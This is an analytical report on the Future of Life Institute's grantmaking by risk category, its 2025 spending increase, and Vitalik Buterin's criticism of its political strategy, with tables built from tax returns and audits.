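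Merve Hickok is president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which signed the declaration. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the money going to rival camps has polarised the field, so officials either embrace or resist "AI safety", while the technology's effects on civil rights need more attention. FLI's coalition is unusually bipartisan, but it hasn't persuaded the White House.

Cumming answered doubts about the alliance by pointing to its breadth. He called AI "the only issue" on which Bannon, Nader, Beck and Sanders are fighting for the same thing. Tegmark told his interviewer the signatories agree that "they're all human". Both answers explain why people would sign the declaration, but not how they would settle a disagreement about a particular law.

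The AFL-CIO Tech Institute and Aguirre already disagree about AI's ability to replace workers. The institute wrote in its supplement that AI has limits and doesn't replace the knowledge and hands-on experience that many jobs require. Aguirre expects AI that can replace a worker outright within years, and his reason for banning superintelligence depends on systems becoming that capable. A union that doubts they will can still back limits on AI in the workplace, but it has much less reason to push for a ban.

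The partners' priorities could also conflict in a negotiation. If AI companies offered strict rules on chatbots for children in return for light regulation of their most powerful models, parents' groups might reasonably accept, because they would get most of what they wanted. FLI would have to refuse, and the advertisements would do little to explain why, because they have covered childhood and work but not losing control of a machine.

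## How do FLI's grants divide among the dangers it campaigns on?

FLI's giving is closer to its campaigns, except on weapons, when grants from its donor-advised fund and its 2025 awards are counted alongside the grants on its tax returns. The returns leave out what FLI paid through the fund. Of the money they list as going to outside organisations between 2021 and 2024, half went to a news project and about 3% to work on losing control of AI. No grant on the returns was mainly about autonomous weapons or power concentration.

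### How to sort the grants

The main source is Schedule I, the list of US grants in each of FLI's tax returns. Intellispect, a database of such returns, has the list for 2021, and Siviq has the one for 2024. The lists for 2022 and 2023 have to be worked out by combining Kindora, which mixes up the dates, with Grantable, which gives the number of grants in each year. This places three of the 24 grants in 2021, five in 2022, four in 2023 and twelve in 2024. These dates exactly match the 29.7% fall in FLI's giving from 2023 to 2024 that Grantable reports. None of the databases has FLI's 2025 return yet.

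Each grant counts in full under the subject that its stated purpose mainly addresses:

- Loss of control, including technical safety research and public information about superintelligence.
- Autonomous weapons.
- Power concentration.
- AI policy and outreach, for work on AI that doesn't single out one of these dangers.
- Other, for everything else, including nuclear war.
- Transfers to the Lightcone Foundation, the Future of Life Foundation or the donor-advised fund, which hold the money or pass it on. These stay outside the percentages.

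Recipients can spend general support as they like, so these grants are classified by the recipient's mission. Redwood Research received general support in 2023 and mainly does alignment research, so its grant counts under loss of control. According to FLI's *Encode* (2025), FLI gave $250,000 in general support to Encode, a group of young people who press policymakers and the public for "human-centered artificial intelligence". This grant is harder to classify because Encode's mission doesn't favour one danger, so it counts as AI policy and outreach.

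The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) received $750,000 for the project that led to its *Converging Risks* report. The project covers AI's effects on nuclear deterrence, bioengineering, "autonomy and lethality", and cybersecurity. Autonomous weapons make up at most a quarter of the project, so this grant also counts as AI policy and outreach.

The classification choice that matters most is where to put the $8.3 million that FLI gave the Improve the News Foundation over three years. FLI gave the purpose as "improved truth-finding tools" in 2021 and as improving the "informational ecosystem" after that. FLI regards control over people's attention as a kind of power, so the money could count under power concentration. This report counts it as other because the stated purposes mention neither AI nor anyone's power. Tegmark founded the news project, so it is closer to FLI than most recipients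 are, but the money isn't a transfer because the foundation spends it on its own work.

The table gives the results in thousands of dollars, with each category's share of that year's outside grants.

| Category | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 0 | 162 (4%) | 0 | 375 (6%) | 537 (3%) |
| Autonomous weapons | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Power concentration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
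| AI policy and outreach | 120 (4%) | 0 | 35 (1%) | 2,305 (37%) | 2,460 (15%) |
| Mixed payment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,470 (39%) | 2,470 (15%) |
| Other | 3,250 (96%) | 4,064 (96%) | 2,392 (99%) | 1,136 (18%) | 10,842 (66%) |
| **All outside grants** | **3,370** | **4,226** | **2,427** | **6,286** | **16,309** |
| Transfers, counted apart | 10,000 | 187,613 | 6,512 | 0 | 204,124 |

The mixed payment went to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2024 to support Encode, The Elders, university research on nuclear war, the Collective Intelligence Project (which works on collective governance of AI), and Tarbell, which pays journalists to report on harms from AI. FLI didn't report how it divided the money, but none of the five is mainly about one of the three dangers.

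The 2022 figure for loss of control is generous because it consists of a grant to the Good Ventures Foundation for a fellowship supporting "promising machine learning researchers", and the stated purpose doesn't mention safety. The 2022 column also excludes $180.9 million in grants made that year to recipients who remain unidentified.

### How much depends on the rule

Other reasonable rules give quite different percentages. In this table each row changes one thing about the four-year total.

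| Rule | Loss of control | Weapons | Power concentration | AI policy and outreach | Mixed payment | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | 3% | 0% | 0% | 15% | 15% | 66% |
| Transfers left in | 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| Number of grants, not dollars | 15% | 0% | 0% | 35% | 5% | 45% |
| AI policy grants and mixed payment split equally among the three dangers | 13% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
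| Improve the News counted as power concentration | 3% | 0% | 51% | 15% | 15% | 16% |
| Recipients linked to FLI's directors left out | 8% | 0% | 0% | 37% | 37% | 19% |

If transfers are included, they make up the remaining 93%, and each danger's share becomes very small. Kindora's profile of FLI shows how misleading it can be to include them. It puts FLI's annual giving at $207.1 million, but that figure adds together three years of grants, and 94% of it went to two affiliates.

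Counting grants instead of dollars raises loss of control's share, but one of its three grants is a $10,000 prize to a company called Effct in a contest about superintelligence. Weapons get a share only if the general AI grants are split equally among the dangers. That share mostly reflects the assumption that every group working on AI in general spends a third of its money on weapons.

The last row excludes Improve the News and $1.3 million for Wise Ancestors, a biodiversity charity with Aguirre on its board. That leaves $6.7 million over four years, nearly three quarters of which went to general AI policy or to the mixed payment.

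Power concentration has received more of FLI's grant money than all other subjects combined if the grants to Improve the News count toward it, and none otherwise. The evidence for counting them is weak, because FLI didn't describe them as work on power concentration when it made them, and it issued its first request for proposals on the subject only in 2024.

### What the returns leave out

The table from the returns greatly understates FLI's support for technical safety research. A charity must name in Schedule I every US organisation to which it gave more than $5,000, but FLI's schedule for 2023 includes only one of the 16 recipients in its annual report for that year. That recipient is The Future Society, a non-profit working on AI governance, listed at $35,000 in the schedule and $365,000 in the annual report. A couple of the others are British, so they wouldn't appear in the schedule,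 but the rest include large American recipients such as FAR AI. The donor-advised fund almost certainly paid most of these grants.

The same thing happened with at least one 2024 grant. FLI's *2024 Grants* lists support for Anton Korinek, a University of Virginia economist who studies the economic effects of transformative AI, but the university isn't among the 12 recipients in FLI's 2024 return.

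FLI and Lightcone put $30.8 million into the donor-advised fund between 2021 and 2024, nearly twice the $16.3 million that FLI gave directly to outside recipients. More of FLI's grantmaking may therefore go through the fund than through its own accounts, and the public can see the fund's grants only when FLI chooses to publish a list of them.

The next table adds the grants with published amounts to those in the returns, again in thousands of dollars. The 2025 column contains seven of the 13 power-concentration awards and the $487,000 for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism.

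| Category | Returns, 2021–24 | 2023 list | 2025 awards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 537 | 4,598 | 0 | 5,135 (18%) |
| Autonomous weapons | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Power concentration | 0 | 0 | 3,646 | 3,646 (13%) |
| AI policy and outreach | 2,460 | 2,516 | 0 | 4,976 (17%) |
| Mixed payment | 2,470 | 0 | 0 | 2,470 (9%) |
| Other | 10,842 | 1,439 | 0 | 12,281 (43%) |
| **Total** | **16,309** | **8,553** | **3,646** | **28,508** |

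This is a better but still incomplete picture of what FLI has chosen to fund. It probably understates loss of control most, because FLI doesn't publish the total cost of its safety fellowships. It also omits most of the engagement grants and the remaining six power-concentration awards. It may count up to about $0.5 million twice, because two recipients on the 2023 list also received money for similar work in 2024.

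Schedule I also omits grants abroad, for which a charity reports only the region. FLI gave $665,111 to recipients in sub-Saharan Africa in 2024, more than the returns list for loss of control across all four years. The available records don't identify the recipients or the purpose of the money.

Even if FLI published everything, putting each grant in one category would still hide the overlap between the dangers. Tarbell's journalists, for example, may report on the inner workings of AI companies, their lobbying, or the risks of their most advanced models. That work could support FLI's case on both power concentration and loss of control.

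### The largest recipients and the jump in 2025

The Silicon Valley Community Foundation received the most in 2024, $2.5 million, but it only passed the money on. Among organisations that used their grants themselves, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI received the most, with $1.5 million in general support. It aims to shape policy, promote research and build a community around making AI systems that are "guaranteed to operate safely and ethically". FAS was next with $750,000. CAF America, which passes donations to charities and universities abroad, received $619,861 for research on nuclear war. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative received $365,000 for its work with Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

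FLI's 2025 accounts don't name recipients. Of the awards with published amounts, the largest is OpenMined's $1.66 million, followed by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's $487,000. FLI also lists a 2025 grant to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, but gives no amount.

FLI's grants rose from $7.3 million in 2024 to $26.7 million in 2025, or 3.7 times the 2024 level, on the auditors' basis. The $6.3 million figure for 2024 isn't comparable because it covers only US organisations. FLI also gave $1.0 million abroad and $125,000 to individuals that year, for a total of $7.5 million. The total in FLI's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2024 is $7.3 million because the auditors class $195,000 of awards with contracts.

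FLI had been planning to give more. In its 2023 annual report, it saw "tremendous opportunity for increased grantmaking activity going forward". Two of its programmes reached the award stage in 2025, on power concentration (up to $4 million) and public engagement (up to $5 million). Even if FLI had paid both in full that year, they would account for less than half of the increase. Their actual share is probably smaller, because FLI's 2025 accounts count a conditional grant as spending only when the recipient has substantially met the conditions, and FLI pays the power-concentration awards in stages, after interim reports.

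After those programmes and the journalism grant, at least $17.2 million is left. The other seven grants on the 2025 list would have to average about $2.5 million each to account for that. In 2024 the largest grant to an organisation that used the money itself was $1.5 million. FLI says the list only highlights some of its grants, so it could have made larger ones that it didn't publish.

FLI could also have moved money within its group, as it did in 2022, but the accounts offer some evidence against this. Auditors normally disclose large dealings with related organisations, and the relevant note lists the $45.2 million that FLI received from Lightcone and smaller debts between the affiliates, but no grant from FLI to any of them. A payment into the donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation wouldn't need to appear there, because the foundation isn't a related organisation.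 FLI made such a payment in 2021, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. If it is correct, much of the increase is money set aside for later grants, not a sudden expansion of the work FLI supports.

The 2025 return will name the recipients. Until then, the published list gives only the subjects:

- The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, for its reporting on AI companies and governments.
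- CARMA, which does research and advocacy on the risks of transformative AI.
- Organized Intelligence, a faith-based initiative in Utah on the ethical and spiritual side of AI.
- The Foresight Institute, for its Existential Hope programme.
- HITRECORD, for digital content about AI.
- An institute that researches marriage and child well-being, for a project called "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI".
- The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.
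- The Talos Fellowship, which helps people start careers in European AI policy.

The sixth description fits the Institute for Family Studies, which supported the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March 2026. If the institute received that grant, FLI had funded one of the declaration's supporters to work on the same theme the year before. A group focused on families has its own reasons to worry about chatbots, so the grant wouldn't make its support insincere, but it would make the coalition's breadth slightly weaker as independent evidence of public concern.

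### Small awards, biodiversity and biotechnology

FLI has also made grants that don't fall under any of its main dangers. In February 2024 it opened two calls that offered researchers $15,000 per successful proposal, to spend as they chose. *Realising Aspirational Futures* (Jones, 2024) explains both calls.

The first call was about the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, a list of global targets for 2030. Applicants had to choose a target on poverty, health, energy or climate, work out how AI had affected it so far, and project whether AI would speed up progress, slow it down or make no difference. FLI's reason was that companies justify their race to build more powerful AI with promises to cure diseases or end poverty, although nobody has shown which capabilities those benefits require. The research would support Aguirre's argument for "Tool AI" if specialised systems are enough, but if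 only a general system could deliver the benefits, his proposed limits would sacrifice more than he suggests.

The other call asked for designs of global institutions to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI). FLI defined AGI here as a system that outperforms human experts at non-physical tasks across a wide range of fields and can learn new skills. It thought a stable world might have no AGI projects, one global project, or several monitored projects, and asked for institutions that could maintain at least one of these arrangements. Applicants had to explain how their design would reduce risks and spread the benefits.

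This call concerns two of the dangers, unsafe AI and concentrated power. A single global project would end the race that FLI blames for unsafe AI, but whoever ran it would have more power than any company today. FLI was aware of this problem, and Jones listed how an institution could "evade capture" among the open questions. The call also left open whether anyone should build AGI. FLI's later demands are closest to the option of having no AGI projects, although Aguirre's plan would still license an AGI if its developer could prove it safe.

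Only two of the 16 winners, Legal Priorities and Metagov, appear to be in the tax return, each with $15,000 for "research into global governance institution design". The other 14 were probably individuals or recipients abroad. If those 14 are added to the 12 grants in the return, the awards make up 16 of 26 grants in 2024, but less than 4% of the money. Counting grants would therefore overstate FLI's interest in development goals and global institutions that year.

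None of the grants in the returns is mainly about biotechnology, even though FLI lists it as one of its three focus areas. The FAS project covers bioengineering among several subjects. On the 2023 list, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, received $769,000 for work on extreme risks in general, which may have included biological threats.

FLI has given more than twice as much to biodiversity as its returns show for loss of control. In 2022 it gave $1,113,685 to the Biocomplexity Survival Alliance to launch the Wise Ancestors platform, and in 2024 it gave Wise Ancestors another $169,000 for "conservation of Earth's biodiversity". Biodiversity isn't one of FLI's focus areas or part of its major campaigns. Aguirre's seat on the charity's board is a more likely reason for the grants than any ranking of threats.

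FLI has also paid the Foresight Institute repeatedly to help people imagine good futures, including $290,000 on the 2023 list and $247,000 in 2024 for a course and toolbox on "worldbuilding". These grants fit FLI's Futures programme but don't address a particular danger.

### Grants beside FLI's own spending

FLI's own staff and contractors do most of its campaigning, so that work doesn't appear in its grants. The table compares the audited figures for two years, in millions of dollars.

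| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | 7.3 (41.7%) | 26.7 (57.9%) |
| Payroll | 3.6 (20.5%) | 5.0 (10.9%) |
| Marketing and communications | 1.9 (10.7%) | 5.8 (12.5%) |
| Legal and professional fees | 2.0 (11.7%) | 4.4 (9.5%) |
| Contracts and awards | 1.2 (6.8%) | 2.0 (4.3%) |
| Travel and events | 0.9 (4.9%) | 1.7 (3.7%) |
| Everything else | 0.6 (3.7%) | 0.6 (1.2%) |

FLI's published share for grants in 2024 was 49%, which would be $8.5 million. This matches the audited figures only if contracts and awards are included. Grants alone were 42%.

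Grants grew faster than anything else in 2025, but FLI also nearly doubled its other spending, from $10.1 million to $19.5 million. Some of its contracts pay for work that it could just as well have funded through grants, and one is large enough to change the comparison. In 2024 FLI paid its largest contractor, the French company Mithril Security, $1,452,708 for "compute security R&D", according to Siviq's copy of the return. That is nearly four times FLI's direct grants on loss of control that year.

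Mithril's work is relevant to the secure chips that would enforce Aguirre's caps on computation, a part of his plan that FLI's 2023 grants didn't cover. FLI also took part in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 funding round on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which are ways of building such checks into chips, but it hasn't published how much it contributed. So FLI paid for research on enforcement before it published Aguirre's essays, but mostly outside its listed grants.

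The rest of FLI's large contractors in 2024 worked on persuasion or advice. Bryson Gillette, a communications firm, received $1,124,927, and Dentons, a law firm, received $439,130 for strategy and lobbying. FLI reported spending $401,201 on lobbying that year, up from $89,004 in 2021 but well under the $1 million that tax law allowed. This is a small amount for a group whose best-known demands are for new laws, but it understates FLI's effort to change laws because advertising, letters and meetings with foreign diplomats don't necessarily count as lobbying under US tax rules.

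### Do the campaigns and grants match?

FLI's grants and campaigns both address loss of control, but the grants have moved from technical research towards policy and outreach. Technical safety research received five of the 16 grants on the 2023 list and 54% of the money. The 2024 and 2025 lists have 14 grants between them, of which none is mainly for technical research and 11 are for AI policy, outreach or studies of AI's wider effects. The returns show one more technical grant in 2024, the $365,000 for work with Russell's centre. Existing fellows will also continue to receive money for several years.

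This change partly fits FLI's campaigns, since an organisation that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence has good reason to fund journalists, religious groups and policy careers. Technical research also has other funders, including the AI companies, while few organisations fund campaigns to stop those companies. But FLI's Statement on Superintelligence would keep the prohibition until scientists broadly agree that such a system can be built safely. Reaching that agreement would require research, and FLI's visible grants now contribute less to that research than they did in 2023.

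The mismatch between FLI's campaigning and its grants is clearest for autonomous weapons. FLI has kept up its campaign against them since Buterin's gift, yet no grant with a published amount is mainly for this work. FLI mentions partner films about the weapons on its grantmaking page but doesn't give a total for them. The most generous estimate of its funding for this work, based on the itemised grants, is $187,500, a quarter of the FAS project.

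FLI can reasonably answer that a treaty campaign depends on diplomacy, which costs little. In 2024 it spent only $23,298 on policy work in sub-Saharan Africa and South America combined, and some of that may have been for the regional talks. But research would also help a treaty, especially research on how inspectors could tell whether a drone's software is choosing the target. FLI doesn't appear to have funded any, probably because it prefers to run this campaign itself. Its nuclear war research programme, worth $3 million according to its September 2022 newsletter, doesn't address the inspection question.

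Of the three dangers, power concentration is where FLI's grants best match its campaigning, although the money came all at once. FLI made the awards the year before it published the Pro-Human AI Declaration, and both the awards and the declaration's clauses on power are mostly about companies. Even with the journalism grant, this work accounts for at most about 17% of FLI's grants in 2025. The awards also pay for indexes, articles and a prototype, while the declaration calls for laws against monopolies and bailouts. Of the nine described awards, only the antitrust project would clearly help prepare such a law.

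## Did the endowment shape FLI's priorities, and was it used as its donor expected?

When Buterin's tokens arrived in May 2021, FLI had been campaigning against autonomous weapons and funding research on controllable AI for about six years, so the gift can't be why it cares about either. The gift better explains two later additions, power concentration and mass advertising. The table gives the date of each emphasis and FLI's spending that year, excluding known transfers to its affiliates and its donor-advised fund.

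| Date | What FLI started | Spending that year, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Grants for AI safety research, with Musk's money | 1.7 |
| July 2015 | Campaign against autonomous weapons | 1.7 |
| 2016 | Campaign against investment in nuclear weapons | 2.7 |
| **May 2021** | **Buterin's gift arrives** | **6.1** |
| June 2021 | Fellowships and grants on existential risk | 6.1 |
| March 2023 | Call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI | 9.8 |
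| July 2024 | Grants against power concentration | 17.4 |
| October 2025 | Call to prohibit superintelligence | 46.2 |
| February 2026 | Television and online advertising | Not yet published |

FLI had the money for 22 months before it called for a pause, and for more than three years before it offered grants on power concentration. If the gift had changed its directors' concerns, the change should have come sooner. The concern about concentrated power was also older than the gift, since the Asilomar principles of 2017 said that superintelligence shouldn't serve a single state or organisation.

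### What else could explain the change

FLI could have written its pause letter without Buterin's gift, because an open letter costs little. In 2015, when it spent $1.7 million in total, FLI launched a letter on weapons that has drawn more than 34,000 signatures. FLI published the pause letter less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and few people would have paid attention to it without ChatGPT. The gift mattered more afterwards, when FLI could pay staff to follow up with lawmakers.

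Industry money explains FLI's advertising better than it explains the pause letter. The main industry group is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that it launched in 2025 with more than $100 million in initial funding. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that an offshoot, Build American AI, would spend at least $10 million on advertising by the following spring. FLI's own advertisements began in the middle of that period, in February 2026.

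Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reported that Leading the Future, which opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", was spending on at least 48 congressional races. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the midterms. The donors include both OpenAI and Anthropic, which want different rules, so not all of that money worked against FLI.

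The industry's side ended up spending less than its opponents. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million as of November 6, with $44.4 million from groups that want stricter rules and $27.9 million from the industry's side. These figures leave out issue advertising, such as FLI's. In February, FLI had good reason to expect that the industry would outspend everyone else, but that reason is weaker now.

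The board best explains why some of FLI's priorities haven't changed. The five directors are the people who founded FLI in 2014, and their two oldest concerns are still among its main ones.

Other groups without a cryptocurrency fortune also turned to politics. The Center for AI Safety led the statement against Anthropic, and several new committees raised money for candidates who favour regulation. A group with FLI's views would probably have become more political after 2023 whether or not it was rich.

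FLI could not have operated on the same scale if Buterin's gift had raised only the $10 million to $25 million he expected. Excluding transfers and the $180.9 million that went to unidentified recipients, FLI spent about $6 million in 2021, $10.5 million in 2022 and $10 million in 2023. If its spending and other income had stayed the same, it would have run out of money around the end of 2022, before the pause letter, with a $10 million gift. With $25 million, it would have run out during 2024, at about the time it was offering grants on power concentration. A poorer FLI would have spent more slowly, but it could hardly have planned an advertising campaign of up to $8 million, which is 17 times its total spending in 2020.

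### Buterin's complaint

Buterin described his expectations in a post on X on March 13, 2026, nine days after FLI published the Pro-Human AI Declaration. In the passages that Bitcoinist reproduced, he wrote that FLI had shown him a plan that covered "all major existential risks (bio, nuclear, AI…)", work for peace, and what he called "pro-epistemics", meaning helping people find out the truth when others are trying to mislead them. He thought so few people were buying SHIB that FLI could never raise much from it. He put the amount FLI did raise at roughly $500 million, which is 20 to 50 times what he had expected.

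*Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (Malwa, 2026) quoted Buterin describing an "internal pivot" after which FLI made "cultural and political action" its primary method. Buterin had raised the matter with FLI several times before he went public.

His general objection is that "large-scale coordinated political action with big money pools" often has unintended effects. It can provoke a backlash or solve a problem in a way that is "both authoritarian and fragile". He gave the example of biological weapons, where he wrote that FLI's main approach was to make AI models and DNA synthesis machines refuse dangerous requests. People can get round such refusals by tricking a model or retraining it. Supporters of this approach might then want to ban open-source AI, because nobody can enforce refusals on a model that anyone can change. After that, they might help one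 trusted company to dominate the world and stop everyone else from catching up, which would give the rest of the world strong reason to resist.

He also expects governments to exempt their own security agencies from any restriction. Those agencies are often a source of the danger, and he gave leaks from government laboratories as an example. The EU's AI Act, which FLI helped to shape, excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. FLI's four demands of September 2026 are likewise aimed at companies. FLI wants binding limits on militaries through its proposed weapons treaty and its call to put Anthropic's red lines into law, but neither covers a secret government project to build superintelligence.

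Buterin is right that refusals are fragile, at least for models that people can download. The later steps in his argument are predictions, and FLI hasn't taken the last one. It has accused Anthropic, the company that most often presents itself as the responsible one, of racing recklessly, and it wants to stop every company from building superintelligence. His word "authoritarian" fits Aguirre's plan for licensed chips better than it fits television advertisements, because whoever issued the licences could use them against opponents.

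He didn't condemn everything. He welcomed FLI's research on avoiding concentration of power, and he praised the declaration for uniting "conservatives, progressives and libertarians".

### The technologies he would rather fund

Buterin calls his alternative d/acc, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It aims to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves more than they help attackers, and prefers those that spread power instead of concentrating it. In *去中心化和民主的差异性防御加速(d/acc)在一年后怎么样了?*, the Chinese translation of an essay on d/acc, Buterin (2025) compared the result to democratic Switzerland and contrasted it with medieval lords in their castles. He shares FLI's fear that badly built superintelligence could permanently take power from people.

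MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's AI Strategy* (2026) lists air filtration, early detection of pandemics and secure hardware as Buterin's main priorities. An air filter shows why he prefers this approach to refusals. It removes airborne germs whoever made them and however they evaded the rules, and persuasion can't disable it. Early detection gives people time to respond to any outbreak, natural or deliberate. Secure hardware would make computers harder for both human hackers and AI systems to break into. His essay also includes open-source vaccines and cryptographic proofs that let people show they are entitled to something without revealing who they are.

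Buterin recently allocated about $40 million to this programme, much of it for secure hardware. Businesses can sell some of these tools, so the work doesn't depend entirely on donors. 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit that interviewed him, promoted a scheme that paid founders of defensive-technology companies a 12-week stipend in return for an option to invest $250,000 in each company.

These technologies protect better against misuse by people than against loss of control. Clean air won't stop an AI that has taken over a company or a power grid, and secure hardware would protect a dangerous AI system as well as it protects a hospital. Defences also take time to spread, since someone has to install filters in millions of buildings.

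In January 2025, according to Bitcoinist, Buterin proposed a much stronger measure for the worst case. The large machines used to train or run near-superintelligent AI would need weekly signatures from several international bodies. If a threat emerged, withholding the signatures could cut the world's computing capacity by 90 to 99% for a year or two. He admitted that persuading the world to accept this would be hard work.

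Buterin's design is at least as drastic as anything in Aguirre's plan and needs just as much political support. But a government couldn't use it to silence a critic or favour a domestic company, because nobody could approve one machine without approving them all. Aguirre's licences could be granted selectively, which would leave room for that kind of abuse. FLI has paid for research on secure chips, so the two men could agree on much of the engineering.

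### Did FLI change direction?

FLI didn't immediately answer CoinDesk's request for comment on Buterin's post. According to Buterin, FLI's justification was that artificial general intelligence was advancing fast and that it had to counter the lobbying budgets of large AI companies. Aguirre had argued similarly a month earlier, telling a local news site in North Carolina that people had "a year or two" left to act. If Aguirre is right, the defences Buterin favours would arrive too late, but both they and long-term research look much better if AI takes longer.

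The Future of Life Institute also describes the gift as "unconditional" on its finances page. An older version of the page used the same word, so FLI probably didn't choose it in response to the criticism. A donor who sets no conditions has no legal claim on how the money is spent. But Buterin says FLI showed him a plan first, and a charity that wins a gift by presenting a plan owes the donor at least an explanation when it departs from that plan. The table compares the plan he describes with FLI's known work since 2021.

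| Part of the plan | What FLI has done since |
|---|---|
| AI | Most of its campaigns and of its grants on specific dangers |
| Nuclear weapons | A $3 million research programme on nuclear war and a film about AI in nuclear command |
| Biological risks | No listed grant mainly about them, though two broader grants may cover them |
| Peace | Campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons |
| Finding out the truth | $8.3 million for the Improve the News Foundation |

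FLI has kept to the plan more closely than Buterin's post suggests, with biology the clear exception. Half of the outside grants on its tax returns for 2021 to 2024 went to the news project. Buterin's example of refusals in DNA machines is hard to check against FLI's spending, because FLI has argued for them more than it has funded them.

He is only partly right about method. FLI was already using culture and politics in 2017, when it released *Slaughterbots* during UN talks, and in 2018, when it was gathering signatures for a pledge. But its grants have shifted since 2023 from technical safety research towards policy and outreach.

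FLI says it wants to counter industry lobbying. That explains its 2026 advertising, but not its calls for governments to impose a moratorium, which began in March 2023, more than two years before Leading the Future existed. Faster progress in AI better explains those earlier calls. When FLI planned its fellowships in 2021, it was prepared for safety research to take decades, but Aguirre now thinks in terms of years.

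### What independence bought

FLI's positions since 2023 would have been awkward for its earlier funders. Musk co-founded OpenAI and started a rival AI company, xAI, in 2023. Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Open Philanthropy, was an early investor in Anthropic. A funder with such interests might not have stopped FLI from asking every leading lab to pause, giving all of them poor grades for existential safety, or publicising an attack on Anthropic the day before its shares began trading. But without Lightcone's funding, FLI would have had to consider how this might affect the next year's grant.

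The Center for AI Safety, however, led that attack and has taken Open Philanthropy's money. Independence made FLI's stance easier to take but wasn't necessary for it. Before the gift, FLI also took positions that Musk, its main donor at the time, might have disliked, although he agreed with it about autonomous weapons and signed its pledge.

FLI's outside income has fallen sharply. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a profile by a conservative research group, reports FLI's own figure for 2023 as $624,714, of which one person gave $600,000. By 2025 donors other than Lightcone gave almost nothing. Open Philanthropy's last known general-support grant was in 2020. This doesn't prove that donors left because of FLI's views. A charity with hundreds of millions of dollars is unattractive to small donors, and FLI barely tried to raise money.

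FLI has lost few allies that anyone can name. A year after the pause letter, InfluenceWatch's 2024 profile still listed it as a participant in the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded. The one documented break is with Buterin, its largest donor, who publicly criticised its strategy. Most charities would worry about their budget after such criticism, but he had already handed over the money, so FLI could carry on unchanged, independent of both him and the AI industry.

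### Nobody outside to say no

Before the gift, Open Philanthropy funded FLI, asked for its plans and budgets, and published doubts about the 2015 grants. Since the gift, FLI has had no outside funder checking its work in this way, and no outsider had to approve its large grants to Tegmark's news project or to the biodiversity charity with Aguirre on its board.

One failed grant shows how FLI's grantmaking can go wrong. In 2022 FLI told the foundation behind *Nya Dagbladet*, a Swedish online newspaper, that it intended to give the foundation $100,000. Expo, a Swedish magazine that monitors the far right, asked about the grant and reported on it in January 2023, calling the foundation pro-Nazi and naming Musk in the headline. FLI replied that it had already decided not to fund the project, that Musk plays no role in its grants, and that Sweden's previous government had certified the foundation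 as charitable and given the newspaper $30,000 in 2021.

FLI withdrew before the article appeared, but its defence doesn't explain why it made the offer. A commenter on the forum thread *FLI FAQ on the rejected grant proposal controversy* doubted that checks at that late stage normally decide whether a grant is a good idea, because a funder that often named a sum and then backed out would cause applicants a lot of trouble. The commenter guessed that something had gone very wrong with this one. An outside funder might have missed the problem too, but it could have demanded changes before paying the next instalment, whereas FLI's directors had to answer only to each other and to public opinion.

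### Musk and the charge of fearmongering

Musk paid for FLI's first grants, and he signed the pause letter in the same year that he set up xAI. Critics who doubted FLI's motives suspected that he wanted his competitors to pause while he caught up. Tegmark called the idea hilarious and said Musk had no role in drafting the letter. FLI now lists SpaceXAI among the companies whose money it refuses. The suspicion also doesn't explain FLI's later demands, since a ban on superintelligence would bind Musk's company as much as OpenAI.

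White House allies make a broader accusation. The day after FLI's Pro-Human Assembly in September 2026, Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported that Sacks had suggested Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated". The resignation had set off a new push for AI reform. Coxon was on the Assembly's programme, so the accusation also concerns FLI. But FLI had called for a ban on superintelligence eleven months before he resigned and had begun advertising in February, so its campaign didn't depend on his departure. The heads of Leading the Future also told Axios that "ideological groups" were spreading misinformation about AI.

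FLI usually answers that it supports tools people can control. A better answer is that Amodei and Altman themselves asked for a slower pace that September, despite their strong commercial interest in reassuring customers. Sacks could reply that their companies want rules to keep out competitors. That may be true, but the restrictions FLI is asking for would hurt those companies most.

### The charge that FLI neglects present harms

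Some of the strongest criticism of the pause letter came from Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models the letter cites in its first footnote. In a joint statement in March 2023, they argued that the letter focused on imagined future minds and ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission, flooding the internet with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data. According to InfluenceWatch, other critics say that FLI serves technology conglomerates whose influence over governments is the real threat.

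Tegmark answered at the time that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. FLI said that it was concerned about discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs as well as future systems. The letter asked whether people should automate away all the jobs.

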